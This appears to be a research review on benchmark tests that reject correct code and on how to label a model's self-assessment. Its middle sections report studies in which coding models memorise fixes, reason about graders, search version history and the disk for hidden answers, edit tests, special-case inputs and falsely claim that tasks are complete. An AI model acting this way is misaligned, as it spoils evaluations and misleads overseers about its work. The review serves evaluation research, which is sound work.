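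OpenAI tested directly for memorization by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had access to the reference fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away in the strongest cases. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected pattern for validating usernames in django-11099. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code that the fix to astropy-13236 had removed. After a short hint, GPT-5.2 named the exact condition added in django-11451.

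These answers prove that the models had stored the fixes. They don't prove that a model used its memory when it solved a particular task, and a model might use a memory that such questions fail to elicit. Other observations would help to separate the explanations:

| Observation | If the model guesses | If it infers from the repository | If it remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detail in repeated attempts | Varies, unless one choice is obvious | Usually the same | Usually the same |
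| Someone removes or changes the clue in the repository | Little effect | The detail disappears or changes | Little effect |
| Questions without access to the repository | The detail appears only as often as chance or convention would produce it | The model can't supply the detail | The model can supply it |
| The project made the change after the model's training data ended | Little effect | Little effect | The model can't supply the detail |

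In Zhang and colleagues' eight training attempts at pandas-53409, two reproduced the project's warning and others used different wording. This mix could reflect either guessing or partial memory, and telling them apart would require repeating the task with a newly invented warning. It is also hard to tell whether a model guessed or remembered an obvious name, because many models would choose it every time without having seen the fix.

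A model that infers a detail from the surrounding code has learned something about the project, so its greater confidence is justified. A model that has memorized what the tests require can also forecast the result accurately, but its confidence won't carry over to a private project with equally vague instructions. If a model guesses the detail, a lower forecast may reflect the odds of matching the test even though the code works.

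OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete reference fix word for word. Newer or less familiar tasks can therefore reduce how much models rely on memory, but models still have an incentive to guess.

### How often models reason about the grader

*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, describes an automated review that looked for such reasoning in a large set of an internal model's attempts at training tasks. One of its categories, "evaluator-aware patching", covers runs in which the model reasons about benchmark mechanics, hidden tests or grading when it decides on the final patch. The evidence is that the model keeps or changes code because of how it expects the grader to behave rather than what it found while debugging.

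The review put 8.78% of runs in this category. Those runs passed 56.39% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all runs, so thinking about the grader was not associated with a higher success rate. It may still have helped, because models may do it more often when a task is hard or vague, and might have done even worse on those tasks without it.

The category also covers more than predictions of unstated requirements. In the team's example, from the project flipt, the model considered whether to restore a test file it had changed. The restored tests would fail, but the model reasoned that the grader might replace them with its own. This reasoning is about which tests will run and doesn't guess at the details they check. The 8.78% therefore can't be read as the share of runs in which a model tailored its code to an overly specific test.

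Models can also try to find the answer instead of predicting it. In the same review, 4.32% of runs retrieved a solution, such as the change from the original pull request, and 72.34% of those runs passed. When the Qwen Team trained a model without penalising such behaviour, 51% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified matched a pattern for seeking the answer. Only 2% did when a monitor penalised these patterns during training.

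*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models on 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. To keep them from looking up the fix, the repositories contained no later commits and the models had no internet connection. Nearly every model still looked for it, typically by searching the version history after an honest attempt had stalled. Some went on to search the raw files in which Git stores old versions, and then the rest of the disk for newer source code or hidden tests.

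These searches were most common on the hardest problems. In SWE-Gym, most of the tasks that the base model never solved had unfair tests. If hard tasks in other collections are similar, finding the answer may often be the only reliable way for a model to pass them during training. Gui argues that models learned to search for answers in training environments that leaked them. If so, the habit would have been especially rewarding on tasks with unfair tests.

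Gui counts remembering a fix as honest work, because the knowledge is already in the model when it starts, while OpenAI counts it as contamination. Both positions make sense, because Gui wanted to know whether a model breaks the rules and OpenAI wanted to know whether a score reflects programming ability.

### When the tests contradict the task

In the qutebrowser and Django tasks, a model that followed the description might still pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) rules this out by using a language model to alter the tests of existing tasks so that they conflict with the description. In one variant, a test expects the wrong value, and in the other, the tests include two incompatible requirements. The researchers kept only the SWE-bench tasks whose altered tests reject both the reference fix and the unfixed code, which left 349 tasks in each variant.

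The models could see and edit the tests, and had up to 10 submissions with feedback after each failure. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so a model could pass only by breaking them. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a wrong expected value and 54% of those with incompatible requirements.

Some models changed the tests. Others wrote code that treated the tested input as a special case, or made an object that compares as equal to anything. The instructions had a large effect. On short programming problems with incompatible demands, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% under the strictest.

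When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero, and most of the remaining passes came from code general enough to cope with unexpected tests. This setting is the closest to training on hidden tests. A model could not have remembered the requirements, because the researchers had just invented them, and had no sensible reason to guess them, because they contradicted the description. By contrast, GPT-5.2's successes on the 31 near-impossible tasks must have come from memory, clues in the repository or guessable requirements.

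When tests are hidden, a model can neither satisfy a demand it has no way of knowing nor report that the demand conflicts with the task. A near-zero pass rate is therefore not evidence that the model has stopped trying to pass the tests. At least some models will report a bad test if they can see it and have an accepted way to do so. When Zhong and colleagues kept the tests visible and let models flag a faulty task for a human and end the attempt, GPT-5's pass rate on tasks with incompatible demands fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

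A model's explanation of its code may not reveal why it wrote the code that way. One task asked for a fix to stop Django from using outdated option names for its MySQL database connection, but the test had been altered to expect the outdated option to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the outdated option priority and explained that this kept the change compatible with older programs. Another model, acting as a monitor, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether Claude had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. A hidden-test label would not settle this, because it would mark any statement that the code works as true.

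*ImpossibleBench* found more cheating on the altered versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, while Gui found more attempts to find the answer on hard tasks. *ImpossibleBench* measures successful cheating, which is easier on easy tasks because a model needs some understanding of the code to satisfy a contradictory test. Gui measures attempts to find the answer, and a model has little reason to look for it unless its own solution is failing.

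### Newer models

The models in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025. Evidence on later models comes from studies that used other tasks and defined cheating differently. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported in June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication.

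*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counts tasks that a model passed by breaking the rules. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 10 of its 78 passed tasks (13%) this way, and the later GPT-6 Astra passed none of its 68 this way. On SWE Atlas TW, another coding benchmark, the count was 5 of 50 passed tasks for Claude Fable 5 and 1 of 50 for Fable 5.1. The difference between the Claude models could be chance, but the difference between the OpenAI models is larger than chance would normally produce.

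These results suggest that more capable models don't necessarily cheat more, but they provide little evidence about subtler ways of aiming at the tests. For example, a model breaks no rule by reproducing a project's exact warning message, or by stating less confidence because it expects a strict grader.

### Graders in the 2026 system cards

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now treat reasoning about graders as a separate topic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It uses "oversight gaming" for cases where the model also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation result is supposed to mean.

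By these definitions, GPT-5.2's remark about hidden tests is metagaming. Whether adding `edit_only` was oversight gaming depends on whether the model did so because of the tests. A model that rated working code as doubtful because it expected an unfair test would fit the definition of oversight gaming well, since the evaluation is supposed to measure its judgment of the code.

A model's written reasoning doesn't capture all of its thinking. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better able to control what it writes there. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the model reasons about being graded at significant rates and doesn't always verbalize this reasoning. Anthropic's earlier card for Mythos Preview also had a section on unspoken awareness of graders in training.

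Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarised the June card, reports that in coding environments where gaming the grader was a particular risk, about 24% of training episodes involved hidden awareness of being graded, and in 6% the model was actively exploiting it. Researchers could usually detect this only by examining the model's internal activity. According to the summary, the awareness changed how the model presented its work, for example by adding caveats, but did not change the code. In real use, the rate fell to about 3%.

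If the summary is accurate, this is the closest evidence so far for the concern about self-assessment, since it describes a model whose statements about its code change because it expects a grader. But the figures are second-hand and come from environments chosen for their risk. The summary doesn't link the caveats to overly specific tests, and a grader that rewards cautious language could equally have produced them.

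Models can also become more honest about their work while still reasoning about graders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it has completed a task. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling the content of its reasoning.

Models often make false reports without any visible plan to do so. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that the reasoning before a misleading report is typically just a brief remark such as "Let me summarize what I've done." Across many models, those that cheated more on agent tasks also made up more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a command-line tool that doesn't exist. The study treats this as weak evidence of a general tendency to bluff, though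 developers' priorities could explain both behaviors. Such a tendency would make forecasts too high regardless of how accurate the tests were, which is consistent with the large gaps that remain after a realistic correction of Kaddour and colleagues' labels.

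## Ways to repair the task, the test or the question

Better labels would make training penalise a model's bluffs instead of its true statements, though they won't stop it from bluffing. A trainer who suspects that a test rejects correct code can complete the task description, change the test, drop the task, grade the code another way, or ask the model a different question.

### Completing the description

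Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) clarified the tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro* while building the benchmark. People rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based on the tests, such as the names of an API's routes. The requirements specify what the code should do, not how to write it. For tasks that create or change functions and classes, an interface section gives the names the tests expect.

Ten months later, OpenAI still found faults that can cause false negatives in roughly a quarter of the public tasks. One likely reason is that each task involves many details. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), which introduces a separate benchmark, reports that the public tasks have about 14 fail-to-pass tests each. If a writer covers everything a test demands 98% of the time, and omissions are independent, all 14 tests are covered in only 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 75% of tasks.

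Dan and colleagues went through the same 731 tasks again with 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours on it. They added a missing requirement to 119 tasks, usually an exact value, string, order or signature. Their two targeted audits had led to only 25 of these additions, and the other 94 came from a final review of the whole set.

A rewritten description was accepted only after a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, solved the task from the new text and passed the hidden tests. This shows that the text is sufficient for at least one developer. But if the tests still rejected 30% of correct fixes, a single correct attempt would have a 70% chance of passing, and the fault would then go unnoticed.

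The results suggest that few such faults remain, at least for the strongest models. In the vuls task, where the tests require `Sample` rather than `Sample.app`, no earlier run had passed. After the engineers stated that the suffix should be removed, all five systems in the comparison solved it. Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark. A submission that passes can't be a false negative, so at most 0.6% of that model's submissions are correct code that the tests reject.

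This limit doesn't apply to other models, which may make different choices. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, fails 12.8% of the tasks. The high pass rate also makes the benchmark nearly useless for training Opus 5 to assess itself. If the model stated 99.4% for every solution, its average Brier penalty would be about 0.006, so examining its code could hardly improve its score. The tests may also let some wrong code through.

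When a task description is complete, a model has no chance to notice that something is missing. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their models had to implement a well-described change, not resolve ambiguity. Dobrovolskii and colleagues give an extreme example from a Julia project. The original issue asked in 68 words for a way to merge two summary tables. The repaired description has 401 words and specifies what happens when values conflict, entries are missing or the tables have different kinds of keys. A label for that task is more trustworthy, but few users write such detailed requests. A model trained only on such descriptions gets no practice at lowering its confidence, or mentioning an assumption, when a request is vague.

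### Changing the tests

Some false negatives come from the grading software, and neither a better description nor a fairer requirement would remove them. In a task from the project flipt, every correct submission has to update a sample settings file. The hidden tests change the same file, and the old grading software couldn't apply the tests' change on top of the model's, so it recorded a failure without testing the code. Such conflicts had caused 44 runs by Opus 5 and another model, GLM-5.3, to be recorded as failures. Dan and colleagues eliminated the conflicts by restoring the affected files before grading. Of the 391 tasks they repaired, 228 had problems with grading or the environment.

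However, they refused to loosen a test to match a description, because they thought this would change what the benchmark measures. Aggarwal and Hu report that Zheng, Shang and colleagues collected 119 tasks publicly reported as faulty for a separate repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. Zheng and colleagues checked their revisions by having models attempt the tasks, whereas Dan and colleagues relied on engineers who hadn't seen the solution.

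Dobrovolskii and colleagues repaired both the descriptions and the tests in Longtail-SWE, a benchmark of 202 tasks in 13 programming languages that other benchmarks rarely cover. One model attempts each task, and another judges whether a failure is the fault of the code or the task. A third model revises the tests or adds to the description. This repeats until three different judges accept the task.

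One example comes from amoc, a project written in Erlang. Erlang programs can store text as a list of characters (a charlist) or in a more compact form called a binary. Modules in amoc had to supply their descriptions as charlists, and the issue was a request to accept binaries too. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three solutions that accepted binaries and didn't change how amoc handled charlists. All three failed the tests, which also required amoc to convert charlists to binaries, as the reference fix does.

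The repaired tests still check that a binary description is preserved exactly. For a charlist, they check that amoc processes it successfully but not how it stores the result. All three solutions now pass, so a true statement that the code works would get the right label. The new check may be a little too loose, because if it tests only for successful processing, a solution that garbled the charlist's text could pass. A test that accepted either a binary or a charlist, but only with the original text, would avoid this.

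The repair left the description unchanged in 63 of the tasks, so Dobrovolskii and colleagues could grade the same submissions with both the old and new tests. Opus 5.5's pass rate rose from 29.1% with the old tests to 67.2% with the new ones. If every submission that passes the new tests is correct, and every submission that passed the old tests also passes the new ones, the old tests accepted only 43% of correct code (29.1 / 67.2). The loosening experiment on SWE-bench Verified implied a similar figure, 45%, for flagged tasks.

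The repair may have favoured the submissions it was tested on. After the three judges had accepted the tasks, the team revised them again using stored attempts from eight of the nine model set-ups in its evaluation. Opus 5.5 itself helped with this review. By contrast, the model that loosened tests for Aggarwal and Hu never saw the submissions.

Loosening a test corrects the labels of the correct submissions it newly accepts but mislabels the incorrect ones. It therefore reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of the newly accepted submissions are correct. A trainer may require a larger share than half, because accepting an incorrect submission rewards the model for a false claim of success.

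To limit this risk, Dobrovolskii and colleagues also had their judges look for wrong submissions that passed, and strengthened the tests when they found any. In one issue from the cardano-ledger project, the task was to remove a certain kind of declaration throughout the code. One solution left five of them in place, and it still passed the old tests. The new suite runs 74 checks, and this solution fails only the five that cover the remaining declarations.

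To check how reliable the judges were, two engineers examined 65 tasks and settled their 25 disagreements. They concluded that 51 tasks were faulty and 14 were sound. The judges caught 49 of the faulty tasks but also rejected 7 of the sound ones. Such false alarms mostly waste computing time when rejected tasks go to repair, but a trainer who dropped every rejected task would lose half of the sound ones. The later review still excluded 35 of the 237 tasks that all three judges had accepted and the team had selected for difficulty.

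### Leaving out doubtful tasks or labels

Dropping a faulty task is the easiest remedy and can't introduce new errors into its tests, but it loses tasks that could have been repaired. An earlier procedure, which accepted only tasks that looked sound from the start, would have kept 68 of the 202 tasks in Longtail-SWE. Some of that difference comes from better software for setting up the projects, but much of it comes from repairing tasks that the earlier procedure would have rejected.

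Filtering also changes the mix of tasks. Dobrovolskii and colleagues cite the builders of SWE-bench Multilingual, who noticed that requiring clear descriptions and unambiguous tests favours small code changes. Removing the flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified would have the same effect, because Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged long tasks far more often than quick ones. A model trained on the remaining tasks would learn to judge its code mainly on short, clearly described work.

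A less drastic option is to keep using the task to train the model's coding and withhold only the self-assessment score. The trainer must then decide which scores to withhold before seeing the test results. In the earlier example, 90% of the code is correct, and the tests accept 60% of correct code and no wrong code. Of 100 submissions, 54 are correct and pass, 36 are correct and fail, and 10 are wrong and fail.

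| What the trainer does | Scored submissions | Of these, labelled 1 | Best stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores everything | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| Withholds the score after every failure | 54 | 54 | 100% |
| Withholds the score for exactly the 36 false negatives | 64 | 54 | 84% |
| Corrects the 36 labels | 100 | 90 | 90% |

A pass under a strict test is usually trustworthy and a failure isn't, but withholding the self-assessment score after every failure teaches the model to be certain, because it is then scored only when it passes. Discarding only the false negatives would also bias the training, even if a trainer could identify them all, because it removes correct submissions and leaves all the wrong ones. Withholding the score for the whole task, whatever the result, avoids this bias, but the code reward still teaches the model to match the tests. There appears to be no published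 trial of withholding only the self-assessment score.

### Grading with a rubric

A trainer can also take the label from a rubric instead of tests. In the method of Gerek and colleagues, an agent explores the repository as it was before the fix and writes a checklist of about ten criteria, with weights from 1 to 3. The agent sees how many lines the reference fix changed but not the fix itself, and it is told to write criteria that any correct solution can meet. A second model then reads the submitted change and marks each criterion as met or not, without running the code. The score is the weighted share of criteria met. The median cost is $0.25 to write a rubric and half a cent to grade a submission.

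The researchers compared these scores with test results for 7,291 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Submissions that passed the tests scored 0.84 on average, and those that failed scored 0.51. On tasks with both passing and failing submissions, a passing submission outscored a failing one 83% of the time, counting ties as half. But 18% of the failing submissions scored at least as high as the average for passing ones.

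The tests cause some of this disagreement. On django-16667, where the tests require the unexplained string "0-0-0", nine of the rejected submissions got a perfect rubric score. In other cases the rubric scores were wrong. A submission to astropy-8707 scored 0.94 although a badly indented line stopped the code from loading. On django-10914, four submissions consisted of the same effective one-line change, but three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24.

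Rubrics aren't fully independent of the tests either. Gerek and colleagues used an automatic search to refine the instructions for writing rubrics. The search rewarded agreement with test results, which they acknowledge can reproduce the tests' mistakes.

A rubric score would also change what the model's stated confidence means. If the label is a fraction instead of 0 or 1, the Brier score is lowest when the model states the expected fraction. The reference fixes score 0.81 on average, so a model that always reproduced them would learn to state about 81%, even if it was certain they worked. Writing a new rubric for the same task also changes a submission's score by 0.11 on average.

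For these reasons, rubrics seem more useful for choosing which rejected submissions a person should examine than for replacing the label. Nobody appears to have trained a model's self-assessment on rubrics, and doing so might teach the model to write code that looks right to a judge that never runs it.

### Asking two questions

"Does the code work?" and "Will the hidden tests pass?" can have different answers, so a trainer could ask both. The model would first state how it interpreted the task, for example that `copy` should take effect. It would then give the probability that its code is correct under that interpretation and the probability that the hidden tests will accept it. The test result is always the right label for the second probability.

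The first answer, about correctness, is harder to label. On tasks with fair tests, the trainer could use the same result to label both answers, but a model could then give the same number for both without being penalized. To learn the difference, it needs some tasks on which the labels differ. Repaired benchmarks could provide them, with the original tests used to label the forecast and the repaired tests used to label correctness. On the 63 Longtail-SWE tasks, the forecast label would be 1 for 29% of Opus 5.5's submissions, and the correctness label would be 1 for 67%.

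The model also shouldn't gain by choosing an easy reading of the request. If it could say it took the request to mean "add a comment", it could be correct every time. Somebody would have to judge whether the stated reading is reasonable, which would bring back disputes like the one over MONAI-2454.

There appears to be no published trial of this design with hidden tests. The closest experiment is in Matsnev's *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026). At each step, models gave one number for their confidence in the next action and another for how incomplete the user's request was. If the incompleteness number reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification. Matsnev tested five models in a simulated online shop and a text game about household jobs, after removing details from half of the requests.

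Agents that gave two confidence numbers recognised incomplete requests better than agents that gave one. In the household game, their F1 score for asking at the right time was 73% higher. But results varied widely between models. In the shop, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83% of the incomplete requests, while GPT-5.1 did so on only 11%. Giving two numbers also seems to have slightly reduced task completion. Across all the tests, these agents completed 27.0% of tasks, compared with 27.8% for agents that recorded one number and 28.6% for agents that stated one number without recording it. The method relied only on instructions, so these results don't show whether a model can learn to keep the two judgments apart when a reward depends on each.

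### Letting the model ask

Under the rewards discussed so far, a model that stops to ask a question fails the task. Several experiments remove that penalty by providing a simulated user who answers.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing much of their detail. Six models then worked from the full issue, from the short version alone, or from the short version with an instruction to question a simulated user. The simulated user was a language model that had the full issue and had to say "I don't know" when the issue didn't contain the answer. It could also name the files that needed changing.

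Asking questions helped all six models. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many tasks this way as it did with the full issue, the highest share of the six, while Llama 3.1 solved only 54% as many. But the models hardly ever asked unless told to, and most were poor at telling a complete issue from an incomplete one. These are old models, and newer ones may behave differently.

A model can also learn what to ask. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write questions for a separate coding agent. Running the agent for every set of questions would have been too expensive, so the reward depended on whether the questions were new, specific to the issue, answerable from its full version, and about the kinds of information that had mattered most in earlier runs.

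| On 250 shortened issues | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| Questions by GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Questions by the trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions. Even the fully trained model asked many questions that the simulated user couldn't answer, with an average answerability of only 37%.

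Newer benchmarks make the conversation more realistic. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) turns 75 fully specified tasks into sessions in which a simulated user introduces the work. *SWE-Clar* (2026) has an agent question a simulated client before it builds anything, and instructs it to treat existing code as evidence, but not proof, of what the client now wants. That instruction suits tasks like the one about `copy`, where the code shows the current behavior but not whether anyone intended it.

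However, the two experiments on shortened issues provide little evidence about overly specific tests. The simulated user could supply the missing information because the researchers had removed it from the issue. The exact wording of a warning was never in the issue, so a user who knows only the issue can't supply it. A simulated user who had read the tests could, but that would in effect add the requirement to the description, and no real user would know what the tests require. Asking the user therefore helps more with ambiguous requests than with incidental details. None of these experiments scored the model's statement about whether its code worked.

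### One task under each remedy

The hidden test for scikit-learn-14520 accepts only a `DeprecationWarning` with the project's exact message. Suppose one submission makes `copy` work and another deprecates it with a clear but differently worded warning. The table shows the label each would get if the rest of its code were correct.

| Remedy | `copy` works | `copy` retired, own wording |
|---|---|---|
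| None | 0 | 0 |
| Put the exact warning in the description | 0, now rightly | 0, now rightly |
| Accept any clear deprecation warning | 0 | 1 |
| Accept a warning or a working argument | 1 | 1 |
| Drop the task or withhold the score | No label | No label |
| Grade with a rubric | A fraction that depends on the criteria | A fraction that depends on the criteria |
| Ask two questions | Correct on its reading: 1; tests pass: 0 | Correct on its reading: 1; tests pass: 0 |
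| Ask a maintainer, who says to retire it | 0, now rightly | 0, still wrongly |

Nobody has published results for these remedies on this task, so the labels described here are inferred from how each remedy works. Putting the warning in the task description makes the labels right, but also reveals to the model that the project chose to retire the `copy` argument. If the test accepted any clear warning, the code that makes `copy` work would still fail. Whether that label is wrong depends on which standard of correctness the trainer uses.

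With two questions, a model that had made `copy` work could state a 90% chance that its code is correct and a 5% chance that it passes the tests. Its penalties would be 0.01 and 0.0025, compared with 0.81 for stating 90% under the original scheme. The correctness label would have to come from a new test that checks whether the argument takes effect.

The user who opened the issue had asked for an explanation, so a simulated user given only that text couldn't tell the model which fix to write. A maintainer could tell the model to retire the argument, and it would then do so. The original test would still reject the model's warning because of its wording, so the trainer would also have to loosen the test.
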